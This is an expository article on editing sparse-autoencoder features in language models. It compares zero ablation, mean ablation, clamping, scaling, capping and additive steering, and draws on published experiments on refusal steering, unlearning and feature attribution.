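# Ablating and Clamping Features in Language Models: Coherence Collapse, Partial Suppression and Precision Steering

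## Features in a language model and how they are edited

Feature editing methods change a language model's behavior by altering its internal activations as it runs, without changing its trained weights. A feature is a direction in those activations that responds to a concept or processing step, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in code. Researchers usually find features with an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They can then ablate a feature by setting it to zero, clamp it at a chosen value, or reduce it partially. They do this to learn how the model works or to change its behavior.

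### From text to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, a program repeatedly picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the result.

Inside the model, each token has its own vector, a list of numbers that at first encodes little more than which token it is and where it stands. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add to it, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at layer $\ell$ as

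$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

This running sum is the residual stream. Each token has its own stream, and the width depends on the model. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) gives 768 numbers per token as a typical small size, with a vocabulary of about 50,000. Gaperon, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for each vocabulary item, and the scores into probabilities. The prediction uses only the final position because attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, so no other position has access to the whole text.

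The additive design makes editing practical. Whatever enters the residual stream at layer 10 is still there at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it, so an edit at one layer carries through to later layers.

### Neurons, features and the sparse autoencoder

Neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward parts, are hard to interpret, though they would be the obvious units to edit. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Silencing it would presumably disturb all four, and nobody could tell which of them had mattered to the result.

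The usual explanation is superposition. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions but far more nearly perpendicular ones, which a model can use to represent more features than it has dimensions. Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) points out that superposition therefore helps the model only if each feature is rarely active, so that overlapping features seldom fire together. If only a few features are active on any one token, researchers can try to recover them by searching for a set of directions such that adding a few of them together nearly reproduces each activity vector.

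An SAE carries out that search. Write $x$ for the residual stream at one token and one layer. The SAE expresses it as

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + e(x).$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector. Each feature $i$ has a fixed decoder direction $d_i$, which we give length one for convenience. The feature's activation, $f_i(x)$, measures how strongly the feature is present on this token. The error term, $e(x)$, is whatever the sum does not capture.

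The activations come from the encoder, the half of the SAE that reads $x$. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the encoder takes a weighted sum of the entries of $x$ for each feature, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then multiplies each activation by its direction and adds everything up. Training tunes both halves to keep the following quantity small, where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction (everything in the equation above except the error):

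$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first part of the loss penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises activation, which pushes most activations to exactly zero, hence "sparse" in the name. An SAE's middle layer is many times wider than its input, whereas an ordinary autoencoder's is narrower. Without the second penalty, the SAE could therefore copy its input without finding any features.

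These dictionaries have grown quickly. In 2023, Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Seven months later, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the stream. They also checked whether the features merely duplicated individual neurons. For 82 percent of the features they sampled from the smallest SAE, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

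The same literature also uses two related designs, transcoders and crosscoders. A transcoder approximates what one component of the model computes from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activity it is given. A crosscoder is trained to find features that several layers share.

Features are initially unlabeled, so a second language model typically reads passages that activate a feature and proposes a description. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) stress in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that such a label is based entirely on what activates the feature. It gives no information about how the feature affects the output, which can only be learned by intervening on the feature.

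### One edit during generation

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, worked with Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini and an SAE of 24,576 features on the residual stream after its sixth layer. They asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, noted which features were active while it refused, and tried turning those up one at a time. Feature 22373 raised refusals most consistently. Suppose a user now asks how to kill a Python process, a harmless question with an alarming verb in it, and the feature is to sit at 12. The edit goes like this:

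1. The model turns the prompt into tokens and runs layers one to six as usual.
2. The encoder converts the stream into activations. This SAE keeps the 32 largest for each token and sets the rest to zero.
3. A program stores the error term, the difference between the stream and its reconstruction.
4. It overwrites one activation, number 22373, with the value 12.
5. The decoder builds a new reconstruction from the altered list.
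6. The program adds the stored error term back and hands the result to layer seven.
7. The remaining layers run normally and produce probabilities for the next token. The program picks one, appends it, and the procedure starts over.

Templeton and colleagues applied their edits to every input and at every token position, so a long answer involves hundreds of small interventions.

The arithmetic of steps 3 to 6 is simpler than the machinery suggests. Replace $f_i$ with a new value $f_i'$, leave all the rest of the equation for $x$ alone, and nearly everything cancels:

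$$x' = x + (f_i' - f_i)\, d_i.$$

If the encoder outputs $f_i = 8$ and the program sets $f_i' = 2$, the edit changes the stream only by subtracting $6d_i$. Kinds of edit differ in the value chosen for $f_i'$.

The cancellation depends on restoring the error term. O'Brien and colleagues treat this step as optional in their general description, though they kept it in their experiments. The reconstruction can miss as much as 35 percent of the variance, so passing it onward without the error term changes the model's activations even when no feature has been edited. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that any measured effect then combines the edit with the damage from an imperfect SAE. They add that even with the error term, the edited vector may be one that the model would never have produced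 by itself.

Putting the error back also restores whatever the SAE missed about the concept being edited. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the sparsity penalty makes their SAEs systematically underestimate nonzero activations. If the encoder outputs 8 when the true strength is nearer 10, setting the feature to zero subtracts only 8, and the remainder stays in the error term. The SAE's coverage of concepts is also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them in their largest SAE. Setting a feature to zero therefore removes the SAE's estimate of one direction, but does not necessarily remove the whole concept.

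The program makes the edit after layer six, so the edit never directly affects layers one to six at any token. It affects layers seven and up both at the current token and through attention to earlier tokens whose streams the program has also edited. The edit can reach the lower layers only through the text. Once it changes a chosen word, the whole model works from that word for the rest of the answer, and the feature's natural activation (the value it would take with no intervention) may drift too. A shift that hardly changes the odds of one token can therefore lead to quite a different paragraph.

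### Testing a feature and controlling a model

Researchers make these edits for two purposes, which have different standards of success. One is to test whether the model relies on a feature in normal operation. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a text in which John says he wants to be alone, ending with "John feels". They then set active features to zero, one feature and one token position at a time, and measured how much each change shifted the model's preference for "sad" over "happy". The two features with the largest effects responded to a wish for solitude and to expressions of sadness. A feature's activation was a poor guide to the effect of ablating it, with a correlation of only 0.12 in the two prompts they analysed most fully. Using the gradient of the output to estimate the effect took less computation than ablation and gave a correlation of 0.81.

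The goal of control is to change a behaviour throughout a whole answer while changing as little else as possible. O'Brien and colleagues achieved the intended change by holding feature 22373 at 12, which raised refusals of unsafe prompts on the Wild Guard test from 58 to 96 percent. But it also raised refusals of safe questions, like the Python example, from 22 to 46 percent on another test set, and cut accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 69 to 36 percent. These results are decent evidence that the feature has something to do with refusal, but holding it at 12 is close to useless as a way of running a model.

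Changing a model's output by editing a feature does not prove that researchers understand the feature. Ronge and colleagues observe that Anthropic's researchers use steering both as a safety tool and to confirm their interpretations of features. When Ronge and colleagues replicated the work on the open model Llama 3.1 8B, they reproduced the basic extraction and steering but found that the steering was sensitive to the layer, strength and context. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe earlier work by Makelov and others in which an edit changed a model's answer through a pathway that had been dormant until the researchers intervened, so the edit did not identify anything the model normally does. Conversely, removing a feature the model uses may not change its output if other pathways carry the same information.

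Both purposes raise the question of how far to turn a feature down. Removing a feature moves the residual stream in the same direction as halving it, but twice as far. Because the later layers are nonlinear, half the change may not have half the effect, and a small difference can grow or disappear as the model reads its own output. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether removal causes failures that partial suppression avoids, such as endless repetition or invented facts, and whether halving a feature still produces the desired change. Many existing experiments push features below zero, or add a fixed vector whether or not the feature is active, so one has to know which edit produced a result before treating it as evidence about removal or partial suppression.

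## Ablating, clamping, scaling and adding: four different edits

With the error term restored, every edit to a single feature adds $(f' - f)\,d$ to the residual stream, where $f$ is the feature's natural activation, $f'$ is its new value and $d$ is its direction. Ablation sets $f'$ to zero, clamping sets it to some other constant, scaling sets it to a multiple of $f$, and additive steering sets it to $f$ plus a fixed amount. Mean ablation, negative clamping and capping are variants of these.

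| Edit | New activation $f'$ | Change to the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | $-f\,d$ |
| Mean ablation | $m$, the average over some reference text | $(m-f)\,d$ |
| Clamping | $c$ | $(c-f)\,d$ |
| Negative clamping | $-c$, often only where $f>0$ | $-(c+f)\,d$ |
| Scaling | $\alpha f$ | $-(1-\alpha)f\,d$ |
| Capping | $\min(f,c)$ | $-\max(f-c,0)\,d$ |
| Additive steering | $f+s$ | $s\,d$ |

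Zero ablation is both a clamp with $c=0$ and a scaling with $\alpha=0$, and zero is the only setting at which clamping and scaling always give the same result. Clamping to a small positive constant gives the feature the same weak activation on every token, while scaling by a small positive $\alpha$ weakens the feature but keeps its pattern across tokens. Mean ablation is also a clamp, with a constant taken from data, though *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) lets the reference value vary by token position.

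The notation in the literature is a trap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write clamping as

$$z_{\text{int}} = z \odot (1-m) + \alpha m,$$

where $z$ is the list of feature activations, $m$ is a mask with a one for the edited feature and zeros elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. Their $\alpha$ is the clamped value itself, and they tried settings from 100 to 575. In *SAIF* (2025) the formula is $z^{\text{new}} = z + \alpha d$, where $z$ is now the residual stream and $\alpha$ is the amount to add. So "$\alpha = 0.5$" could mean half of the feature, a constant activation of 0.5, or half a unit more than before.

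The term "capping" is also ambiguous. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes activation capping along a direction that tracks how closely a model keeps to its default assistant persona. The method replaces the stream's projection on that direction, $p$, with $\max(p,\tau)$. This is a floor, which raises values below $\tau$ to $\tau$ and leaves higher ones alone, whereas a ceiling of the kind in the table lowers high values. The researchers chose $\tau$ from the projections of 912,000 sampled responses, and they had to apply the floor at several layers at once before it had a useful effect.

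### What "30 percent of natural activation" could mean

Suppose a feature takes the values 0, 2, 10 and 4 on four successive tokens, and someone proposes to clamp it to 30 percent of its natural activation. The first three edits in this table loosely fit that description, and the other four are for comparison.

| Edit | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
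| Clamp to 30% of the maximum | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Scale by 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Cap at 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Clamp to −3 where active | 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Add −3 | −3 | −1 | 7 | 1 |

The clamp raises the feature's activation on tokens 1 and 2, and lowers the average over the passage only from 4 to 3. Scaling lowers the average to 1.2 and capping lowers it to 2. Scaling keeps the proportions between tokens, while capping leaves weak activations unchanged and lowers strong ones to the cap. On token 3, which has the strongest activation, all three edits give 3 and subtract $7d$ from the stream, so an experiment that edited only that token would get the same result from each.

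The effect of clamping a feature to a fraction of its maximum activation also depends on the text used to measure that maximum. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) describes a feature in Google's small model Gemma 2B that responds to evolution and natural selection. Its highest activation was 10.88 over 176,000 tokens of hazardous-biology questions and 2.6 over the same amount of ordinary web text. Clamping the feature to 30 percent of the biology maximum, about 3.3, would hold it above its highest observed level on every token of the web sample. Describing this edit as "suppressing the feature to 30 percent" would be misleading, because it would amplify the feature on that text.

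*Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) instead sets the strength of an additive edit in proportion to the mean nonzero activation across an SAE's features on reference prompts, because the same raw number can be large for one model and small for another. For the single feature in the example, the mean nonzero activation is 16/3, or about 5.3, and 30 percent of that is 1.6. The method's formula also passes on the decoded features without the error term, so the stream changes by the SAE's whole reconstruction error as well as by the intended amount. To repeat a feature edit, other researchers therefore need to know the operation, the reference value and how the error term was treated.

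### Tokens on which the feature is silent

On a token where $f=0$, zero ablation, scaling and capping leave the stream unchanged. Clamping to a nonzero constant and additive steering still change it. If both use the same constant $c$, they make the same edit on that token, since the clamp adds $(c-0)d = cd$ and additive steering also adds $cd$.

An SAE feature is inactive on most tokens. In the smallest SAE of Templeton and colleagues, fewer than 300 of about a million features are active at a time, so the average feature fires on fewer than three tokens in ten thousand. A feature's activations cluster by topic, so a bridge feature will fire many times in an article about bridges and never in a cake recipe. Ablating it would have no effect on the recipe, while clamping it would alter the residual stream at every word. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp features even at the marker that opens the sequence,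 which all later tokens can attend to.

This makes ablation and scaling much less likely to affect unrelated text, provided that the encoder detects the concept well. If the encoder also fires on harmless passages, the edit changes the model's processing of those too. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports a similar problem. Its method clamps selected features when they fire, to make a model lose hazardous knowledge, but activations were rarely exactly zero, so a rule of "clamp whenever $f>0$" applied too often. The researchers raised the threshold slightly to clamp fewer tokens and, they suspected, reduce false positives. They also tried separating detection from the edit by clamping a different feature, one associated with refusal, whenever any of the selected features passed the threshold.

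Like ablation, a conditional clamp of this kind is selective about where it acts, but the researcher still chooses the size of the edit. Zero ablation, by contrast, can never subtract more than the encoder found. In Guo and colleagues' formal version of this distinction, a steering edit is one fixed vector for all prompts, whereas an ablation edit varies with the prompt because it is made of that prompt's activations.

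### Factors between zero and one

Scaling subtracts $(1-\alpha)f\,d$ from the stream. For a small enough move, the change in any output $F$, such as the log-probability of an answer, is the edit multiplied by the local slope:

$$\Delta F \approx -(1-\alpha)\,f\;d^{\top}\nabla F.$$

To this first-order approximation, halving a feature has half the effect of removing it, and this would hold for wanted and unwanted effects alike. Partial suppression can therefore offer a better trade-off than full removal only if the effects are nonlinear in $\alpha$, for example if most of the desired change happens early as $\alpha$ falls and most of the damage happens late.

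Guo and colleagues compared slope-based predictions with actual zero ablations across four pairings of a model and an SAE. Where an ablation had any effect, the predictions had the right sign in 91 to 97 percent of cases. A correct sign doesn't guarantee a correct size, and they note that the effect of the full ablation also depends on how the slope changes along the edit. The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. When Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak", ablating one feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating another raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large.

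A small change in $\alpha$ can also change other features abruptly. Many SAEs keep only features that pass a cutoff, and a slight movement of the stream can push a feature across it. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) found that even interventions with a factor of 0.9 changed the set of selected features in 19 to 25 percent of cases. Among zero ablations that changed the selection, the features that entered or left accounted for most of the change in coefficients, on average 73 to 84 percent of its squared size in the public SAEs. A feature that enters jumps from zero to near the cutoff. This jump occurs in the SAE's description of the stream, and the stream itself may have moved very little, so a graph of "features affected" can exaggerate how sharply the model reacted.

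### Clamping Claude 3 Sonnet

In the best-known clamping experiments, Templeton and colleagues express clamp values as multiples of the highest activation that the feature reached over the SAE's training data. If that maximum is 10, "5×" means an activation of 50, and "0.3×" would give the row of threes in the table above. They clamped the feature at every token and left the error term in place.

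They typically tried values between −10 and 10 in these units, and usually had to go outside the feature's observed range to get an interesting result. Setting the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10× made the model begin to identify itself as the bridge. Setting a feature for code errors to 3× made the model produce an error message for a correct program. Setting the same feature to −5× on a program with a misspelt variable made the model give the output of the corrected program. Setting an addition feature to 5× made the model report that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3.

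The researchers suspect that the clamp needs such large values because it raises one feature alone, while in normal text several related features would rise together. That seems plausible, and it would mean that clamping a feature at exactly its natural maximum gives a weaker signal than a real mention of the concept. It also means that a clamped model is in a state that text would almost never produce, with one feature far too high and the features that usually accompany it inactive.

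At about 100 times the maximum in either direction, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated indefinitely. This result is relevant to coherence collapse, but only loosely to suppression. If the observed maximum is $M$, setting the feature to zero moves the stream by at most $M$ on any token within the observed range, and scaling it down moves the stream by less. A clamp at $-100M$ moves the stream by at least $100M$, even on tokens where the feature was inactive. Pushing the feature up also caused repetition. The experiment shows that a large enough displacement along one direction breaks the model, but it gives no reason to expect the same from setting a feature to zero.

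The same work also compared clamping with additive steering. The researchers took seven cases in which clamping a feature had worked and tried to match each by adding a vector, computed from a few example texts as the average activity on examples of the concept minus the average on counterexamples. The added vector worked about as well in two cases, but in the other five they could not find a useful strength. This does not show that clamping beats addition, because the direction changed along with the edit. The two operations are also close at values as large as theirs, because clamping a feature at 10 times its maximum adds between 9 and 10 times that maximum to each token, depending on how active the feature already was.

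### Below zero

The usual kind of SAE encoder never outputs a negative activation, but a program can set one. The decoder then adds a negative multiple of the feature's direction. Setting the activation to zero already removes the feature's contribution, so a negative value pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction, though people often describe this as stronger suppression.

Farrell and colleagues traced the whole path for one question. It asked why captive bats harbour less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people, and Gemma 2B chose the correct answer, A, with a probability above 99 percent. The researchers lowered the evolution feature on the tokens where it fired:

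- At 0, which is zero ablation, they saw no noticeable change.
- At −5 there was still very little.
- Between −10 and −15 the model began to move from A to C.
- By about −20 it gave C more than 99 percent.

Accuracy on unrelated exam questions held steady at values down to −30. From this and wider tests, the researchers conclude that zero ablation does not remove knowledge effectively and that negative values are necessary.

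However, the model moved to a particular wrong answer with the same confidence as before, whereas a model that no longer knew the answer should spread its probability over the four options. The researchers leave open whether their edit destroys information or replaces it with something else. Replacement looks more likely for this question, since $-20$ is nearly twice the size of the feature's natural maximum, with the opposite sign, and may well carry a meaning of its own to later layers.

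They also compared a fixed negative value with a negative multiplier, $f' = -kf$. In the four-token example, a multiplier of −1 gives 0, −2, −10 and −4, so the edit is largest where the feature was strongest. The fixed value produced similar unlearning with fewer side effects, especially when they edited several features together. Both edits push the feature below zero on every token where it is active, so neither is partial suppression.

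### Zero as a reference value

Zero ablation is practical because researchers can't adjust its strength until they see an effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) used it on an image encoder because it "has no strength to tune". But zero must fairly represent the absence of whatever is ablated, and whether it does depends on what that is.

Zero is a doubtful stand-in for the absence of a signal from an attention head, the part of a layer that moves one kind of information between tokens. The head's output is a vector that may never have been all zeros in training. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) write in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that there is "no special meaning" to zero in such a case. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) makes an exception for networks trained with layers randomly switched off. Later components read whatever the head writes to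 the shared stream, so zeroing even an irrelevant head can give them input unlike any they received in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried both zero and mean ablation while reducing a model to the parts needed for one task. With zero ablation, the researchers had to keep more components to preserve good performance.

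Mean ablation holds the component at its average over some set of texts. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), this deletes whatever varies across those texts and preserves whatever is constant. Resample ablation inserts the component's real output on another input, so the choice of input controls what changes. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activity from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the English, while patching in activity from the Italian version of the original prompt changes the language but keeps the landmark. Zeroing the component disturbs the landmark and language information together.

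Replacing a feature with its average can also mislead in a nonlinear model. Suppose a later layer reacts only when our example feature exceeds 5. Mean ablation sets the feature to 4 and never triggers the layer, but resampling from the values 0, 2, 10 and 4 triggers it one time in four. *The Hydra Effect* therefore distinguishes ablating with an average activation from averaging the effects of many ablations.

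Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, offer the clearest account of what goes wrong with a bad reference value. Replacing a component's output can hurt a model in two ways. Deletion removes information that the model was using. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that the model treats the input as a different one, or receives a combination of signals that it never met in training. Someone measuring a component's importance wants to know about deletion alone. Their solution is to replace the component with whichever constant does the least damage:

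$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(X; a),\, M(X)\big).$$

Here $M(X)$ is the intact model's prediction for input $X$, $M(X;a)$ is its prediction with the component held at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are. No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower average loss than $a^*$. A random replacement, as in resampling, has a loss equal to the average loss of the constants it draws, which cannot be lower than the lowest loss among them. Since the constant $a^*$ carries no information about the particular input, any extra damage from zero or mean ablation must come from spoofing.

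Li and Janson found that this extra damage was large. They tested heads and feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should continue with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1 percent as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0 percent as much as mean ablation. The methods also ranked components differently. Li and Janson compared each ranking with that of a benchmark ablation, which swaps in activity from the same sentence with other names. The rank correlation with the benchmark was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

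The choice between zero-ablation and mean-ablation can determine whether an effect appears. An independent researcher trained an SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and found a feature that fires when a word or phrase recurs. A model needs this kind of signal for induction, which is predicting "B" after "A" because "A B" appeared earlier. Zero-ablating one attention head in that layer cut the feature's activation by 57 percent, but replacing the head's output with its mean over the same test sequences raised the activation by 7 percent. The first result alone would have suggested that the head drives the feature. The effect sizes come from a single run on one layer. For a different feature and a different head, both methods gave a drop of about 30 percent, so the two methods don't always disagree.

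The 57 percent may have been an artefact, but the mean-ablation result does not establish this, because every test sequence contained a repetition. If the head writes a similar "this has occurred before" signal on each of them, that signal is part of the mean, and mean ablation would have left it in place. The result rules out that the feature depended on variation in the head's output between those sequences, but the feature could still have depended on the constant part. A mean over ordinary text, with and without repetitions, would have been a better test.

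Unlike heads, SAE features are zero on most tokens. Templeton and colleagues treat zero as the default condition, so later layers usually operate without any given feature active. The combination of features can still be unnatural, as when a Golden Gate Bridge feature is set to zero while features for San Francisco, suspension bridges and the colour of the paint are all active. Mean ablation does not obviously improve on this. The mean of a rare feature is almost zero over broad web text, but it can be high over texts about the feature's topic, in which case the edit inserts the concept wherever it was missing. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) counts the replacement value and the reference distribution among the choices that researchers often leave implicit.

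### Inferences from each edit

Ablation tests whether a behaviour needs the feature, but it can miss a feature that has a backup. In a toy circuit that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, either A or B is enough to produce an output, so removing only one changes nothing. A changed output is evidence that the model relied on the feature, subject to the worry about spoofing, but an unchanged output doesn't settle whether it did.

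Clamping a feature to a high value on text where it is normally inactive tests whether the feature is sufficient to cause a behaviour. The addition feature passed this test, since the model added where the code specified multiplication. However, the clamped value was five times the feature's natural maximum, and the feature may have a different effect at ordinary strength. A closer test of sufficiency is to copy the feature's natural activation from a prompt that produces the behaviour into a similar prompt that does not, and check whether the behaviour appears.

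Li and Janson's definitions also distinguish clamping from scaling. They call an ablation total if the replacement value is independent of the input, and partial if it depends on the input. A clamp at any constant is therefore total, even at ten times the maximum, because the values 3, 3, 3, 3 don't show which token mentioned the concept. Scaling by 0.3 is partial because the values 0, 0.6, 3 and 1.2 still carry the whole pattern, and a later layer that compares tokens could recover it. If a behaviour survives scaling, the remaining 30 percent may have been enough to support it. If it changes under a clamp, the cause may be the lost pattern or the new level. Comparing clamps at several constants can separate these causes, because every clamp loses the same pattern. Capping removes only the differences above the ceiling, so it tests whether strong activations have effects that moderate ones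 don't.

Additive steering shifts the feature's value by the same amount at every token, so the differences between tokens stay the same. In the example, subtracting 3 turns 0, 2, 10 and 4 into −3, −1, 7 and 1. If the model's behaviour changes, it is sensitive to the direction, but it may not have been using the feature on that text.

Large negative clamps may also work because the encoder identifies the right passages and any large push there would have the same effect. Farrell and colleagues tested this by intervening only where the original features were active, but pushing along the directions of randomly chosen features instead. In Gemma 2 2B, this produced substantially less unlearning and more damage to ordinary text prediction, so the particular directions mattered. In the older Gemma 2B, the random directions worked as well as the original ones. On the bat question in that same model,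 however, clamping other features active on the prompt either failed to change the answer or caused large side effects, so the biology features were still somewhat more precise.

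## Features a model computes with, and why removing one may change little

Farrell and colleagues zeroed the evolution feature, and Gemma 2B's answer about bats did not change. The model may never have used the feature, or it may have had the same information available elsewhere. Telling these apart requires knowing what the feature does inside the model.

A computation-level feature is one that later layers use to work out an answer, rather than one that mainly promotes particular words in the output. The term is not settled, and researchers more often speak of input features, output features or causally necessary features, each defined by a measurement. The addition feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is a good candidate. It made the model report 3 for 1 times 2, but a feature that merely promoted the token "3" could have done the same. A proper test would change the numbers in the program and check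 whether the wrong answer changed with them.

### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give each feature two scores. Both start from the logit lens, a shortcut that treats a vector from the middle of the model as if it were the last layer's output and finds the tokens it promotes. Applied to a feature's decoder direction, the logit lens gives a list $\ell$ of the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most.

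The input score compares the list with the text that activates the feature. The researchers take between 20 and 100 sentences in which the feature fires strongly, and pick the token with the highest activation in each. If $T$ is the set of those tokens, the score is the share of them that appear in the list:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}.$$

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience,", turn the feature far up, and find the token in $\ell$ that now ranks highest among the model's predictions. With $p$ for its probability, $r$ for its rank and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary,

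$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{edited}} - P_{\text{unedited}}.$$

The bracket is almost exactly one for any token near the top, and the unedited term is close to zero on a neutral prompt, so the score is roughly the probability that the edit gives to the feature's best token. The edit raises the feature's activation by ten times that of the strongest feature on the prompt. A high output score means that this large increase makes the model produce the expected word, but the model may still be able to produce that word without the feature.

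Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between scored low on both, so one might look there for computation-level features, which neither reflect the input text nor promote particular output words. But low scores alone don't show that a feature takes part in computation, because a feature that did nothing would score low too.

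The scores help in choosing features for steering. A feature for hair in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and at a suitable strength it made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. On AxBench, a test that rates steered text for presence of the concept, fluency and fit to the instruction, leaving out features with output scores below 0.1 raised the result from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, but they are comparing their results with lower SAE results that AxBench's creators had published. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the gain is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07. All of the feature edits amplify features, so they don't show whether a feature with a high output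 score is also a good one to suppress.

### Detecting text, feeding later layers, pushing words

A feature can detect something in the text, feed later processing or directly influence output words. These roles can overlap, because detection concerns what turns a feature on, while the other two concern its effects. A detector that affects the output at all must also feed later processing or directly influence output words.

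A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B fires on the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005, so by these scores it is a pure detector. Arad and colleagues saw no steering effect when they turned it up moderately, but when they turned it up a lot, the model wrote "school" repeatedly. The later layers evidently processed the text as if the last word had been "primary" and predicted the next word from that, so the feature feeds later processing.

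A feature in layer 18 that fires on "contact" is a borderline case. Its input score is 0.87 and its output score is 0.22, high enough to count as both an input and an output feature. With the feature turned up, the model repeated "lenses". As with "school" for the "primary" feature, this seems to be a likely next word for a word that isn't there, but the output score is tens of thousands of times higher. The reason is probably that "lenses" is one of the 20 tokens on the feature's list, while "school" is not on the list for "primary". By layer 18 the feature's own direction already points partly towards the continuation, so the feature both promotes a word directly and contributes to further computation. Arad and colleagues found more widely that features with high input scores tend to produce words that commonly accompany their top token, and they suspect that features with high scores on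 both measures are worse for steering. The input and output roles are better thought of as effects that one feature can have in different proportions.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, measured such effects by exact zero ablation. They studied features that respond to a single vocabulary item and its variants, because it is clear what such a feature represents. They zeroed each feature wherever it was active and recorded the change in its token's logit, the score the token has before the model converts scores into probabilities. Each feature had a control of similar strength from the same SAE. Across seven full-depth combinations of a model and an SAE family, zeroing the features lowered their tokens' logits significantly more than zeroing the controls did in 178 of 208 layers.

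These effects are highly statistically significant but mostly small. In Gemma 2 2B with Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, deleting a feature changed the token's logit by an average of −0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.26 in the last quarter. A change of −0.26 multiplies the token's odds by 0.77, and a change of −0.02 multiplies them by 0.98, which is too small to notice in the text. Across six models, deleting features for numbers and digits lowered the logit by 0.52 on average, compared with 0.06 for ordinary nouns. The measurement is a little odd for early layers, where a feature for "dog" presumably fires on the word "dog" itself. A model rarely predicts the same word twice in a row, so the feature's main role is probably not to raise the logit of "dog" at that point.

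The researchers therefore also applied the logit lens to every layer after the deleted feature and measured how much the readings changed. Deletions in the first quarter of Gemma 2 2B caused 7 to 16 times as much total disruption downstream as deletions in the last quarter, depending on the SAE. Cho and colleagues conclude that early features feed the layers after them, while late features shape the output directly. That seems broadly right, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. The total appears to add up the changes over all later layers. If so, an early edit in this 26-layer model has seven to nine times as many layers to disrupt as a late one, which could explain much of the gap.

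### A French feature that stopped the writing and not the reading

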